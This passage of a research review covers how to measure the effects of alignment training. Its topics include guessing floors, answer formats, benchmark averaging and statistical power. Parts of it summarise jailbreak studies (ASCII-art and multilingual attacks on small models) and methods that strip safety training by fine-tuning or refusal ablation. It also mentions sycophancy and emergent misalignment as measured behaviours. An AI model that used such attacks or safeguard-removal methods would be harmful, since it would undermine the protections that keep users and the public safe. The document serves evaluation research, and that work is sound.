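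By late 2026, the broad claim that sudden abilities are only artefacts of the metric no longer held. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the metric explains some reported cases, but sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such transitions in small models. A finer score is therefore worth trying first because it takes little effort, but if the finer score is also flat, the experiment needs an easier test.

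### How wrong options affect the score

A finer score for a multiple-choice test has to account for the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how software turns a model's probabilities into a mark. The software takes the log-probability of the correct option, converts it to a probability, divides that by the total probability of all the listed options, and gives a mark of 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

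They then measured how closely each of these quantities correlated with pretraining compute on each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. After the probability was divided by the total for all the options, the correlation was that high on only about 40% of the questions, and for accuracy it was that high on even fewer.

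This happens because accuracy depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. If a model gives the correct option 40%, its answer counts as correct when the three wrong options get 20% each, but wrong when one of them gets 50%. More training can shift probability among the wrong options in ways that are hard to predict, and these shifts do not cancel out over many questions. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it did not restore the correlation.

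Scores based on the probability of the correct text, such as bits per byte, can show gains from preference training even when the model's first choice stays the same, but they are also easier to misread. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, so a model whose score improves may only have become more familiar with the writing style shared by all the options. It is safer to check the probabilities of the wrong options too.

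### When a lettered question measures the format

Multiple-choice tests usually label the options with letters and require the model to answer with a letter. The model must match the answer it favours to the right label, which weaker models often cannot do. Their scores are then close to chance however much they know about the subject.

Completion-style scoring avoids this step. The prompt contains only the question, such as "What is the Earth's core mainly made of?", and the software computes how probable each option is as a continuation. Long answers tend to be less probable because they contain more tokens, so the software usually corrects for length.

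*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared the two formats on ten benchmarks. It used 15 base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training. The table gives some of the results as percentages. ARC-Easy consists of simple school science questions, and random guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

| Model | ARC-Easy, lettered | ARC-Easy, completion | MMLU, lettered | MMLU, completion |
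|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0 | 63.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0 | 78.9 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6 | 75.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.4 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 51.1 |

On the lettered version of ARC-Easy, the two Pythia models are less than a point apart and both are at chance, but the larger one leads by 9.2 points when the test uses completions. A researcher who used only the lettered version would conclude that the larger model, with nearly seven times as many parameters, knew no more school science than the smaller one.

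Factors other than size also matter. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, could use the letters, while the first version of OLMo-7B could not. Gu and colleagues followed a later version of OLMo-7B through training. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens while its completion score was already rising, and then the lettered score overtook the completion score.

The standard scores each model in both formats and keeps the better result. This is sensible for ranking base models, but it can distort an alignment effect. If the untrained copy does better with completions and the trained copy with letters, the difference between their best scores reflects the change of format as well as any change in knowledge. Comparing the copies within each format avoids this. A gain that appears only with letters probably means that the training taught the model to answer lettered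 questions, which SFT can easily do.

Many newer models no longer have this problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, follows the same standard but uses only the lettered version of MMLU, because all the relevant models scored much better with it. The format floor now mainly affects very small models, base models with little pretraining, and checkpoints from early in training.

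### Ceilings

A test that is too easy compresses differences in the same way. In the worked example, raising ability from 3 to 4 moves the score from 96.4% to 98.7%, again about 2 points. Feng and Yang's GPT-2 model was probably near such a ceiling before DPO.

If the answer key is reliable, though, a ceiling is less of a problem than a guessing floor. The score of a model that gets nearly everything right varies little, so detecting the 2-point gain at the top takes only about an eighth as many questions as at the bottom. But answer keys often contain mistakes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, cite a review of MMLU that found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 of its 57 subjects. Near the top of such a test, a better model can lose marks because the key counts some of its correct answers as wrong.

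The scoring method can also limit how high a model scores. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when it chose a letter from a list of options, but 69.0% when each answer was scored separately as a completion. Without the list, a model cannot compare the options, and a sensible answer may score lower than one with more common wording. One rule for choosing tests excludes those that are too hard or too easy by requiring a starting score between 0.05 and 0.9.

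### Averages over many benchmarks

Researchers often report an average over many benchmarks, partly to reduce noise. This works when the training affects most of them. If most are at their floor, the average hides the effect. Suppose training raises one benchmark by 10 points and leaves nine others at chance. The average rises by only 1 point, and random variation in the other nine scores adds noise. If all ten benchmarks are equally noisy, the ratio of effect to noise is about three times smaller in the average than in the benchmark that improved.

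Heineman and colleagues provide some evidence of this from pretraining. They trained models on 25 different collections of text and checked, for each pair of collections, whether the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. When models were ranked by ARC-Easy, the two sizes agreed for 93.0% of pairs. They agreed for 77.0% when models were ranked by the average of all 30 benchmarks. Models this small can solve hardly any of the mathematics problems, and ranking by the average of the mathematics benchmarks gave agreement for only 42.3% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

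Adding questions can have the same effect as adding benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues chose 16 MMLU subjects for how well they separated models relative to noise, and this subset ranked the models more reliably than the full set of 57. Floor effects are probably not the only reason, since benchmarks and subjects also differ in quality. The study compared pretraining data rather than alignment methods, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

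### Checking for a floor

The simplest check is to compare the untrained model's score with chance, allowing for the size of the test. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guesses will score between about 22% and 28% in 95 out of 100 tests. Both Pythia models are well inside that range on lettered ARC-Easy.

A model that gives the same answer every time scores that answer's share of the key, so chance is not always one divided by the number of options. This may be why OLMo-1B scored 37.9% on the lettered version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A shuffled-answer baseline accounts for such habits. The researcher keeps the model's answers, shuffles the answer key among the questions, rescores the answers, and repeats this many times. The average is the score the model would get if its answers had nothing to do with the questions.

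The method is most useful for measures with no obvious chance level. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied whether AI agents take the same actions when a task comes in a different language. Shuffling the records of actions among the tasks showed how much agreement would arise anyway. For Qwen3-8B, this floor was 0.314 on one benchmark and 0.947 on another, so the raw scores were not comparable. The correction is

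$$\kappa = \frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

where $S$ is the raw score and $c$ the measured floor. It reduced the agreement between languages from 71–73% to 15–18%. The correction gives every test the same zero point, but it cannot recover a difference that the floor has hidden. In the worked example it stretches the 2.2-point gain to 2.9 points, and stretches the noise by the same factor.

It also helps to run the test on a larger model from the same family. If the small model is at chance and the larger one scores well, the test works but is too hard for the small model. If both are at chance, as the Pythia models were, the test may be too hard for both or the format may be the problem, and trying a second format can help show which. Two models can also get similar scores without either being near a floor. In the study of Indian financial regulation, models from one family with 20 billion and 120 billion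 parameters scored 76.8% and 77.1%, both well above chance, so the extra parameters apparently did not help with those questions.

A newer approach makes the test gradually easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave models varying amounts of help with benchmark questions and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. The paper aimed to predict the accuracy of larger models from smaller ones. The same procedure could help in an alignment experiment, because two copies of a model that score zero on the original test may need different amounts of help to reach the same accuracy.

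## When inability is scored as safety

A floor effect makes a weak model look bad on an exam but good on many safety tests, where the lowest score is the best one. A model that cannot write working malware will produce no harmful code, even if it rarely refuses to try.

### Compliance and competence

To produce harmful output, a model has to comply with the request, and its answer has to be good enough to do harm:

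$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{competent}\mid\text{complies})$$

A model's rate of harmful output depends on how often it complies, which is mostly a matter of propensity, and on how often its compliant answers are competent, which is a matter of capability. Suppose training cuts compliance from 80% to 20% in two models. If 5% of the weaker model's compliant answers are competent, its rate of harmful output falls from 4% to 1%. If 80% of the stronger model's are competent, its rate falls from 64% to 16%. Compliance fell equally in both, but the measured drop in harmful output is 3 points in the weaker model and 48 in the stronger one, a 16-fold difference.

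Both rates fell by a factor of four, so a researcher could compare ratios instead of differences, but ratios are hard to estimate from small counts. On 100 prompts, the weak model would give about four harmful answers before training and one after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The rate of harmful output also cannot show which factor changed. If training leaves compliance at 80% but damages the model's competence, reducing it from 40% to 10%, the rate falls from 32% to 8%, again by a factor of four. Training can make a model refuse more and still raise the rate. If compliance falls from 80% to 60% while better instruction-following raises competence from 5% to 20%, the rate rises from 4% to 12%.

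### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured the two factors separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They compared released chat models with copies whose safeguards they had removed, which amounts to measuring an alignment effect in reverse. The main comparison used Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

One way of removing the safeguards was to fine-tune a model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another, refusal ablation, needs no training. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then edits the weights so the model can no longer write to that direction. The researchers measured compliance on open-ended dangerous requests and competence on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, then multiplied the two to estimate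 "effective dangerous capabilities".

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the modified copies complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on the knowledge test, but accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The gap between original and modified models therefore widened with size. By this measure, equally effective refusal training prevents less harm in a small model because the model has less knowledge of dangerous biology.

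The raw figures probably understate this trend. Correcting for guessing on the test's four-option questions lowers the smallest model's score from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%, which makes the largest model's score twice the smallest's.

The product is only a rough estimate of harm. It combines averages from two sets of questions, and it assumes that a model complies equally often whether or not it can answer correctly. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may overestimate what models can do.

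The overestimate may be worst for small models. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with larger losses in smaller models. These losses did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. Refusal ablation had little effect on quality, so it gives a cleaner comparison.

### Jailbreak tests of small models

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusal training. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 small models and three larger ones with plain harmful questions and with five kinds of jailbreak. The ASCII-art attack hides the harmful word in a picture made of typed characters, and the multilingual attack translates the question into other languages, including some with little training text. The table gives some of the success rates as percentages.

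| Model | Plain questions | ASCII-art attack | Multilingual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 63.8 | 8.9 | 20.0 |
| MobileLlama-1.4B | 30.8 | 31.9 | 7.5 |
| MobiLlama-1B | 21.0 | 23.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.9 | 18.0 | 7.8 |

Some weak models seemed safe under attack because they couldn't decode the ASCII art or understand the language of the prompt. TinyLlama seemed far safer under the ASCII-art attack than when asked directly. MobileLlama seemed as safe as Llama3-8B under the multilingual attack, although it gave harmful answers to five times as many plain questions. Yi and colleagues read the replies of the three weakest models and found that many were meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the grader had counted as harmless.

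The grader was Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Yi and colleagues chose it over a simpler rule that searches replies for typical refusal phrases. Nonsense contains no such phrases, so the rule would have counted it as a successful attack. The same meaningless reply can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the grader.

Attack success can also rise as models improve. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 63 models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* For the first SmolLM family, the average success rate across all the ways of asking was 39.8% at 135 million parameters, 59.9% at 360 million and 67.1% at 1.7 billion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger versions are better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The pattern does not hold in every family; the larger Gemma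 models were more resistant than the smaller ones.

Even successful attacks often produced little of use. Wang and colleagues examined the replies that their grader had labelled harmful and found that several weak model families, including TinyLlama and SmolLM, mostly repeated themselves. In one example, TinyLlama kept repeating a single obvious way to injure someone without adding any detail. A high attack success rate for such a model shows that it rarely refuses, but is weak evidence of how much it could help an attacker.

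Repetition is only an indirect sign of low quality. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness directly. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then applied eight jailbreaks. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A jailbreak can make a model less competent while making it more compliant, so the rate of harmful output under attack may be low because the convoluted prompt impaired the model.

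In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests that included a web address, and the models could fetch the page before answering. Llama 3.2 3B fetched the page for 64.2% of English requests and 98.0% of Swahili ones. Once it had the page, it gave a harmful answer to 40.0% of the English requests and 10.8% of the Swahili ones. The model was more likely to proceed with a harmful request in Swahili, but less able to complete it.

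In another part of the study, four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. An automated audit classed 40.0% of their non-harmful replies as genuine refusals and 51.5% as either citing language difficulties or failing to give a usable answer. A test that recorded only harmfulness would have counted all the non-harmful replies as safe.

### Incoherence after fine-tuning

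Fine-tuning can create the same problem in a previously coherent model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts.

One task, a set of multiple-choice science questions, taught the models to reply with a single letter. Some of the Qwen models then answered harmful prompts with single letters too. A single letter doesn't help an attacker, but Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, probably because its training data included few conversations like them. It therefore scored inability as harm. After this training, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and from 6.8% to 35.8% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

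An error like this can make a safety method look more effective than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning to preserve the original safety training. It cut the 4-billion-parameter model's rate from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%. Some of that improvement may have occurred because the model was writing full sentences again, which the grader could judge properly.

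The choice of grader mattered even when the replies were mostly coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general instructions and scored them with Llama Guard and a second grader that checked only whether the model complied. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, measured harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose overall. This can happen if the model attempts more of the requests but gives safe or useless answers. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models, possibly because small models' replies are less coherent.

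### Vacuous neutrality

Tests of social bias can also reward inability. *Fairness is Not Silence* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) tested nine chat models of roughly 0.5 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi families. The models answered BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about characteristics such as age, religion and disability. Each question has three options: an answer that fits a stereotype, an answer that goes against it, and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the text does not settle the question, so "unknown" is correct. In the disambiguated version, the text contains the answer.

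For disambiguated questions, the bias score is

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{answered}}} - 1$$

where $n_{\text{answered}}$ counts every reply except "unknown" and $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts those that fit the stereotype. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1 and one that always goes against it scores −1. A score of 0 is supposed to mean neutrality, but a model that picks options without reading the question also scores about 0, because it picks both kinds of answer equally often. For ambiguous questions, the score is $s$ multiplied by the model's error rate, so a model that always answers "unknown" scores 0 there as well.

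The Qwen models had bias scores close to zero, but their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were only about 16% on ambiguous questions and 20% on disambiguated ones. Manduru and Domeniconi call this "vacuous neutrality" and attribute it to random guessing or evasion.

A simpler explanation may be that the Qwen models answered A to nearly every ambiguous question. In each of the eleven categories, all three models had the same F1 score on these questions, between 15.4% and 16.9%. Random guessing among three options would give about 33%. A model that always answers A is right a third of the time, which gives an F1 of 50% for that letter, zero for the other two, and an average of 16.7%. Manduru and Domeniconi also report that the Qwen models chose A too often. Three models of different sizes are unlikely to match so exactly by chance, so the prompt format or the software that read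 the answers may be at fault, and in either case the low bias scores are not evidence of fairness.

The other families show why interpreting a bias score requires knowing how competent the model is. Phi-3.5-mini had low bias and also answered between 68% and 94% of ambiguous questions correctly. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored between 70% and 88% when the text contained the answer, but at most 21% when the right answer was "unknown". It could evidently read the questions, so its tendency to name a person without evidence is a real failing. On the bias score alone, it looks worse than Qwen, whose score is almost uninformative.

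Compressing a model can have a similar effect. When Manduru and Domeniconi stored the weights of Phi-4-mini at lower precision, its F1 scores fell by around 70 to 80% in most categories. Its measured bias fell in several categories, such as religion, and rose in others. A researcher who looked only at the categories where bias fell could have mistaken the loss of ability for a gain in fairness.

### Truthfulness and informativeness

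An early version of this problem arose with TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score without answering any questions. TruthfulQA therefore graded informativeness separately and reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, but larger models were more informative.

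Uninformative replies only partly explained the small models' advantage. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot avoid answering. They had apparently learned more of the misconceptions in their training text.

The trend later reversed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that chat models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose with general capability, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that the test no longer measured much beyond what ordinary capability benchmarks already did.

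### Correlating safety scores with capability

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. To detect it, they collected the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on standard capability benchmarks. They computed how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlated across models, then extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. It accounted for 72% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models. Each model's value on this component is its capability score. To check a safety benchmark, they correlate these capability scores with the models' results on it.

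A positive correlation means that more capable models score as safer. The correlation was 0.80 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and −0.73 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Among base models, it was 0.90 for the disambiguated BBQ questions, which a model can answer by reading carefully, and 0.25 for the ambiguous ones.

On plain harmful requests, the correlations for base models were between −0.41 and −0.54, meaning more capable models did more harm. For chat models, the correlations were mostly close to zero. The decomposition predicts this difference. Base models have had no refusal training, so their harmfulness depends mainly on competence, while chat models also differ in how often they refuse.

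Because the method compares different models, it cannot show whether a particular alignment training run changed a model's values or its abilities. Developers of more capable models may also do more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect. With 22 models, the estimates are also imprecise. For example, the correlation of 0.29 for ambiguous BBQ questions among chat models is compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.63.

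A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret. It can come from a flawed or insensitive test, as Ren and colleagues note, or from refusals offsetting greater competence. In the safety gap study, most of the original Llama models had similarly low effective dangerous capabilities at every size, even though the larger ones knew much more. A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant either, and Ren and colleagues still recommend measuring properties that improve with scale.

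### Separating refusal from failure

The most direct remedy is to report refusals, useless answers and nonsense separately. The table shows two invented training runs, each tested on 100 harmful prompts.

| Outcome | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Usable harmful answer | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong or useless attempt | 54 | 14 | 26 |
| Nonsense | 10 | 2 | 50 |

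Both runs cut usable harmful answers from 16 to 4, run A by teaching the model to refuse and run B by damaging it. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction in tests of ten African languages, where models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their replies were linguistically inadequate. The paper calls this "incidental non-assistance" and does not count it as proper refusal.

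Using more categories adds grading work and room for error. Nawal and colleagues compared their automatic grader with native speakers on a five-point harmfulness scale. The two sets of scores matched exactly for 85% of English replies, 81% of Chinese replies and 78% of Hindi replies. Researchers can check a grader by labelling a sample by hand, but with 200 replies, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

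Automatic measures of coherence take fewer resources but miss some incoherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model. High perplexity helped them find the single-letter replies. Perplexity would have missed the repetitive answers that Wang and colleagues found, which were fluent and had low perplexity. A repetition measure or a separate coherence grade can catch those.

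Researchers studying emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, often discard incoherent replies before computing a rate of misbehaviour. The remaining replies may not be typical, so researchers should also report the share they discard. If training makes half of a model's replies incoherent, that is itself a large effect.

Another remedy is to test models only on requests they have been shown to understand. Azime and colleagues generated two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario in AfriGuard. If a model gives useful answers to the safe prompts but not to the unsafe ones, inability is less likely to explain the difference. A similar check is needed when a model's answers to two-option questions are close to chance.

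This selection leaves fewer test items, and those that remain are likely to be easier. It must also treat both copies of the model alike. If researchers keep only the items that the trained copy understands, they may remove the evidence that training damaged it. One solution is to choose the items by testing the untrained copy, then report how many of them the trained copy still understands.

Nikolić and colleagues use harmless questions with known answers, so no one has to judge dangerous content. Researchers can measure how many a model answers correctly, train it to refuse them, and then count refusals and errors separately. But a newly trained refusal to do arithmetic may be easier to break than a refusal to help with a weapon, so the method measures competence more convincingly than it measures real safeguards.

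## Random variation and what a null result can show

Two copies of a model can get different scores even if alignment training had no effect, or the same score even if it did. A researcher can estimate the chance of either error before training anything, because it depends on the size of the test and the amount of random variation.

### Where random variation comes from

A researcher who repeated an experiment from the beginning would get a slightly different result, for four main reasons.

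| Source | What changes on a repeat | What reduces its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Which questions are in the test | More questions, and the same ones for both copies |
| Answer sampling | Which answer a model gives to a fixed question | Several answers per question |
| Prompt wording | The phrasing of questions and instructions | Several phrasings |
| Training seed | The order of the training data and other random choices | More training runs |

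Rerunning a test on the same questions shows only the variation from answer sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always gave the same answers, the one with 52 would not be reliably better, because a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against trying to reduce variation by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always give its most probable answer. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model is certain to get each question either right or wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance when the model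 gives one random answer per question, so the test is no more precise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that even at temperature zero, rounding errors can make the same model answer differently on different hardware or when the computer is processing other requests.

### The minimum detectable effect

If a model shows a behaviour in a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers, the standard error of that share, which is the typical size of its random error, is

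$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the difference between two independently tested models, the squared errors add up:

$$\text{SE}(p_1-p_2) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

By convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold in half of all experiments. For the difference to be significant in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

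Suppose two models score near 50% on 200 items each. The standard error is 3.5 points for each score and 5.0 points for the difference, so the smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect is about 14 points. With 1,319 items, the size of the GSM8K test, the smallest detectable effect is about 5.5 points. Halving it takes four times as many items. With the 50 prompts of each kind that Pant used, it would be about 28 points, so the small differences in harmlessness between SFT and DPO in that study are almost uninformative.

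Low power also exaggerates the effects that experiments do find. If the true effect is 5 points and each model answers 200 items, the experiment has only about a 17% chance of finding a significant result in the right direction. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 9.8 points, so every such result is at least about twice the true effect.

Taking several answers per question helps when answer sampling causes much of the variation. Wang found that sampling usually causes more variation than the choice of questions does when both models answer the same questions. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 points to 6.8. Miller gives these figures as 13.2 and 7.5 because of a small error in the variance of the difference.

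### Rare behaviours

The number of answers needed per model to detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

$$n = 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 80 answers per model, while a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. Training has halved the rate in both cases. But near the floor the difference is twenty times smaller, and the random variation shrinks much less.

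Random variation is a serious problem for safety tests of small models, which often produce few usable harmful answers even before training. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect such a fall only about 23% of the time, even with a test that looks only for improvement. Half of the eight test sets Kaur examined had enough prompts to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

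A small test can still put an upper limit on a rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%. But this doesn't show that training lowered the rate if the untrained copy's rate might also have been below 0.57%.

### Comparing copies on the same items

Both copies in an alignment experiment normally answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Kübler and colleagues exploit this with a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Questions that both copies get right, or both get wrong, give no evidence about which copy is better, so the test ignores them. Let $b$ be the number that only the untrained copy gets right, and $c$ the number that only the trained copy gets right. If training had no effect on accuracy, each disagreement would be like a coin toss,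 and

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose that on the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the trained copy solves 84 that the untrained copy missed and misses 48 that the untrained copy solved. The scores differ by 2.7 points, about half of the 5.5 points that a test treating the two scores as independent can reliably detect. McNemar's test, which compares the copies problem by problem, gives a statistic of 9.8, so the difference is clearly significant. Because the copies disagree on only 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is 0.87 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.4 points.

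On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that two independently tested models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the models' results by problem or averaging over several answers to each problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing helps more when the two copies disagree less often. Kübler and colleagues studied compressed models, which usually behave much like the originals. Alignment training may change more answers, so pairing may help less. If two copies each score 50% and their successes are unrelated, they will disagree on half the items and pairing will not help.

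The number of disagreements is worth reporting separately because gains and losses can cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed version. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

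### Repeated and related answers

Twenty answers to each of 50 prompts make 1,000 answers, but they hold less information than answers to 1,000 different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of answers to those 50 prompts would be equivalent to only 100 independent ones.

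Related questions cause the same problem. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for clusters, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the corrected standard error was three times as large. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was almost twice as large. Tice and colleagues asked each behaviour question in eight formats, which also form a cluster. If the clusters are all the same size, the simplest remedy is to average the scores within each one and calculate the standard error from those averages.

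In a multi-turn audit, the independent unit may be the whole attempt. If a tester sends a hundred messages, each building on the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. Another trial requires starting over with a different tester or seed.

### Error bars on small tests

Miller bases error bars on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent scores has an approximately bell-shaped distribution. A 95% confidence interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that test scores need error bars but argue that this method makes them too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

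The method fails when a model gives the same result on every prompt. If none of its answers to 50 prompts are harmful, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0% to about 7%. In their simulations of small tests with related questions, Miller's cluster correction still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters performed well.

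In practice, the disagreement is fairly narrow. Miller's method, which relies on the central limit theorem, assumes many questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for tests of that size. Even with 100 questions, Miller's method and Wilson's formula give almost the same interval for a score of 50% (40.2% to 59.8% and 40.4% to 59.6%, respectively). But successful alignment training often pushes the rate of a bad behaviour close to zero, where the methods differ most, so the Wilson interval is the safer default for this kind of work.

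### Prompt wording

A test usually has one wording for each question, and another wording might give a different result. In July 2026, researchers spent five days measuring how much wording affects the results of alignment tests. They used MASK, which tests honesty, APE, which tests whether a model will attempt to persuade people, and a sycophancy test of their own. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, they generated 26 variations of the prompts, with changes such as typos, a different tone or a hypothetical framing. They tested 14 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered the original prompts 20 times and each variation four times.

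Changing the wording of prompts had mostly inconsistent effects across models and tests, and more capable models were not clearly less sensitive to it. Many scores on the original prompts were close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move in one direction. In the sycophancy test, though, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. The clearest pattern was that hypothetical framing made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, although a few Llama models accounted for most of that trend.

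The study was too small to show that wording doesn't matter. MASK and APE had only two base prompts each, so each variation got eight yes-or-no scores per model. Near 50%, a score based on eight independent answers has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. With more than 1,000 combinations of model, test and variation, about 50 would look significant by chance. The result for hypothetical framing is more credible than an isolated exception because it appeared across models, but it comes from only three base prompts.

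An alignment experiment can account for differences in wording by giving both copies of the model the same set of phrasings and treating the versions of each question as a cluster. It also helps to examine the effect of training for each phrasing separately. If training reduces a behaviour only under the wording used in the training data, averaging over several phrasings could make a narrow effect look like a weak general one.

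### Training seeds

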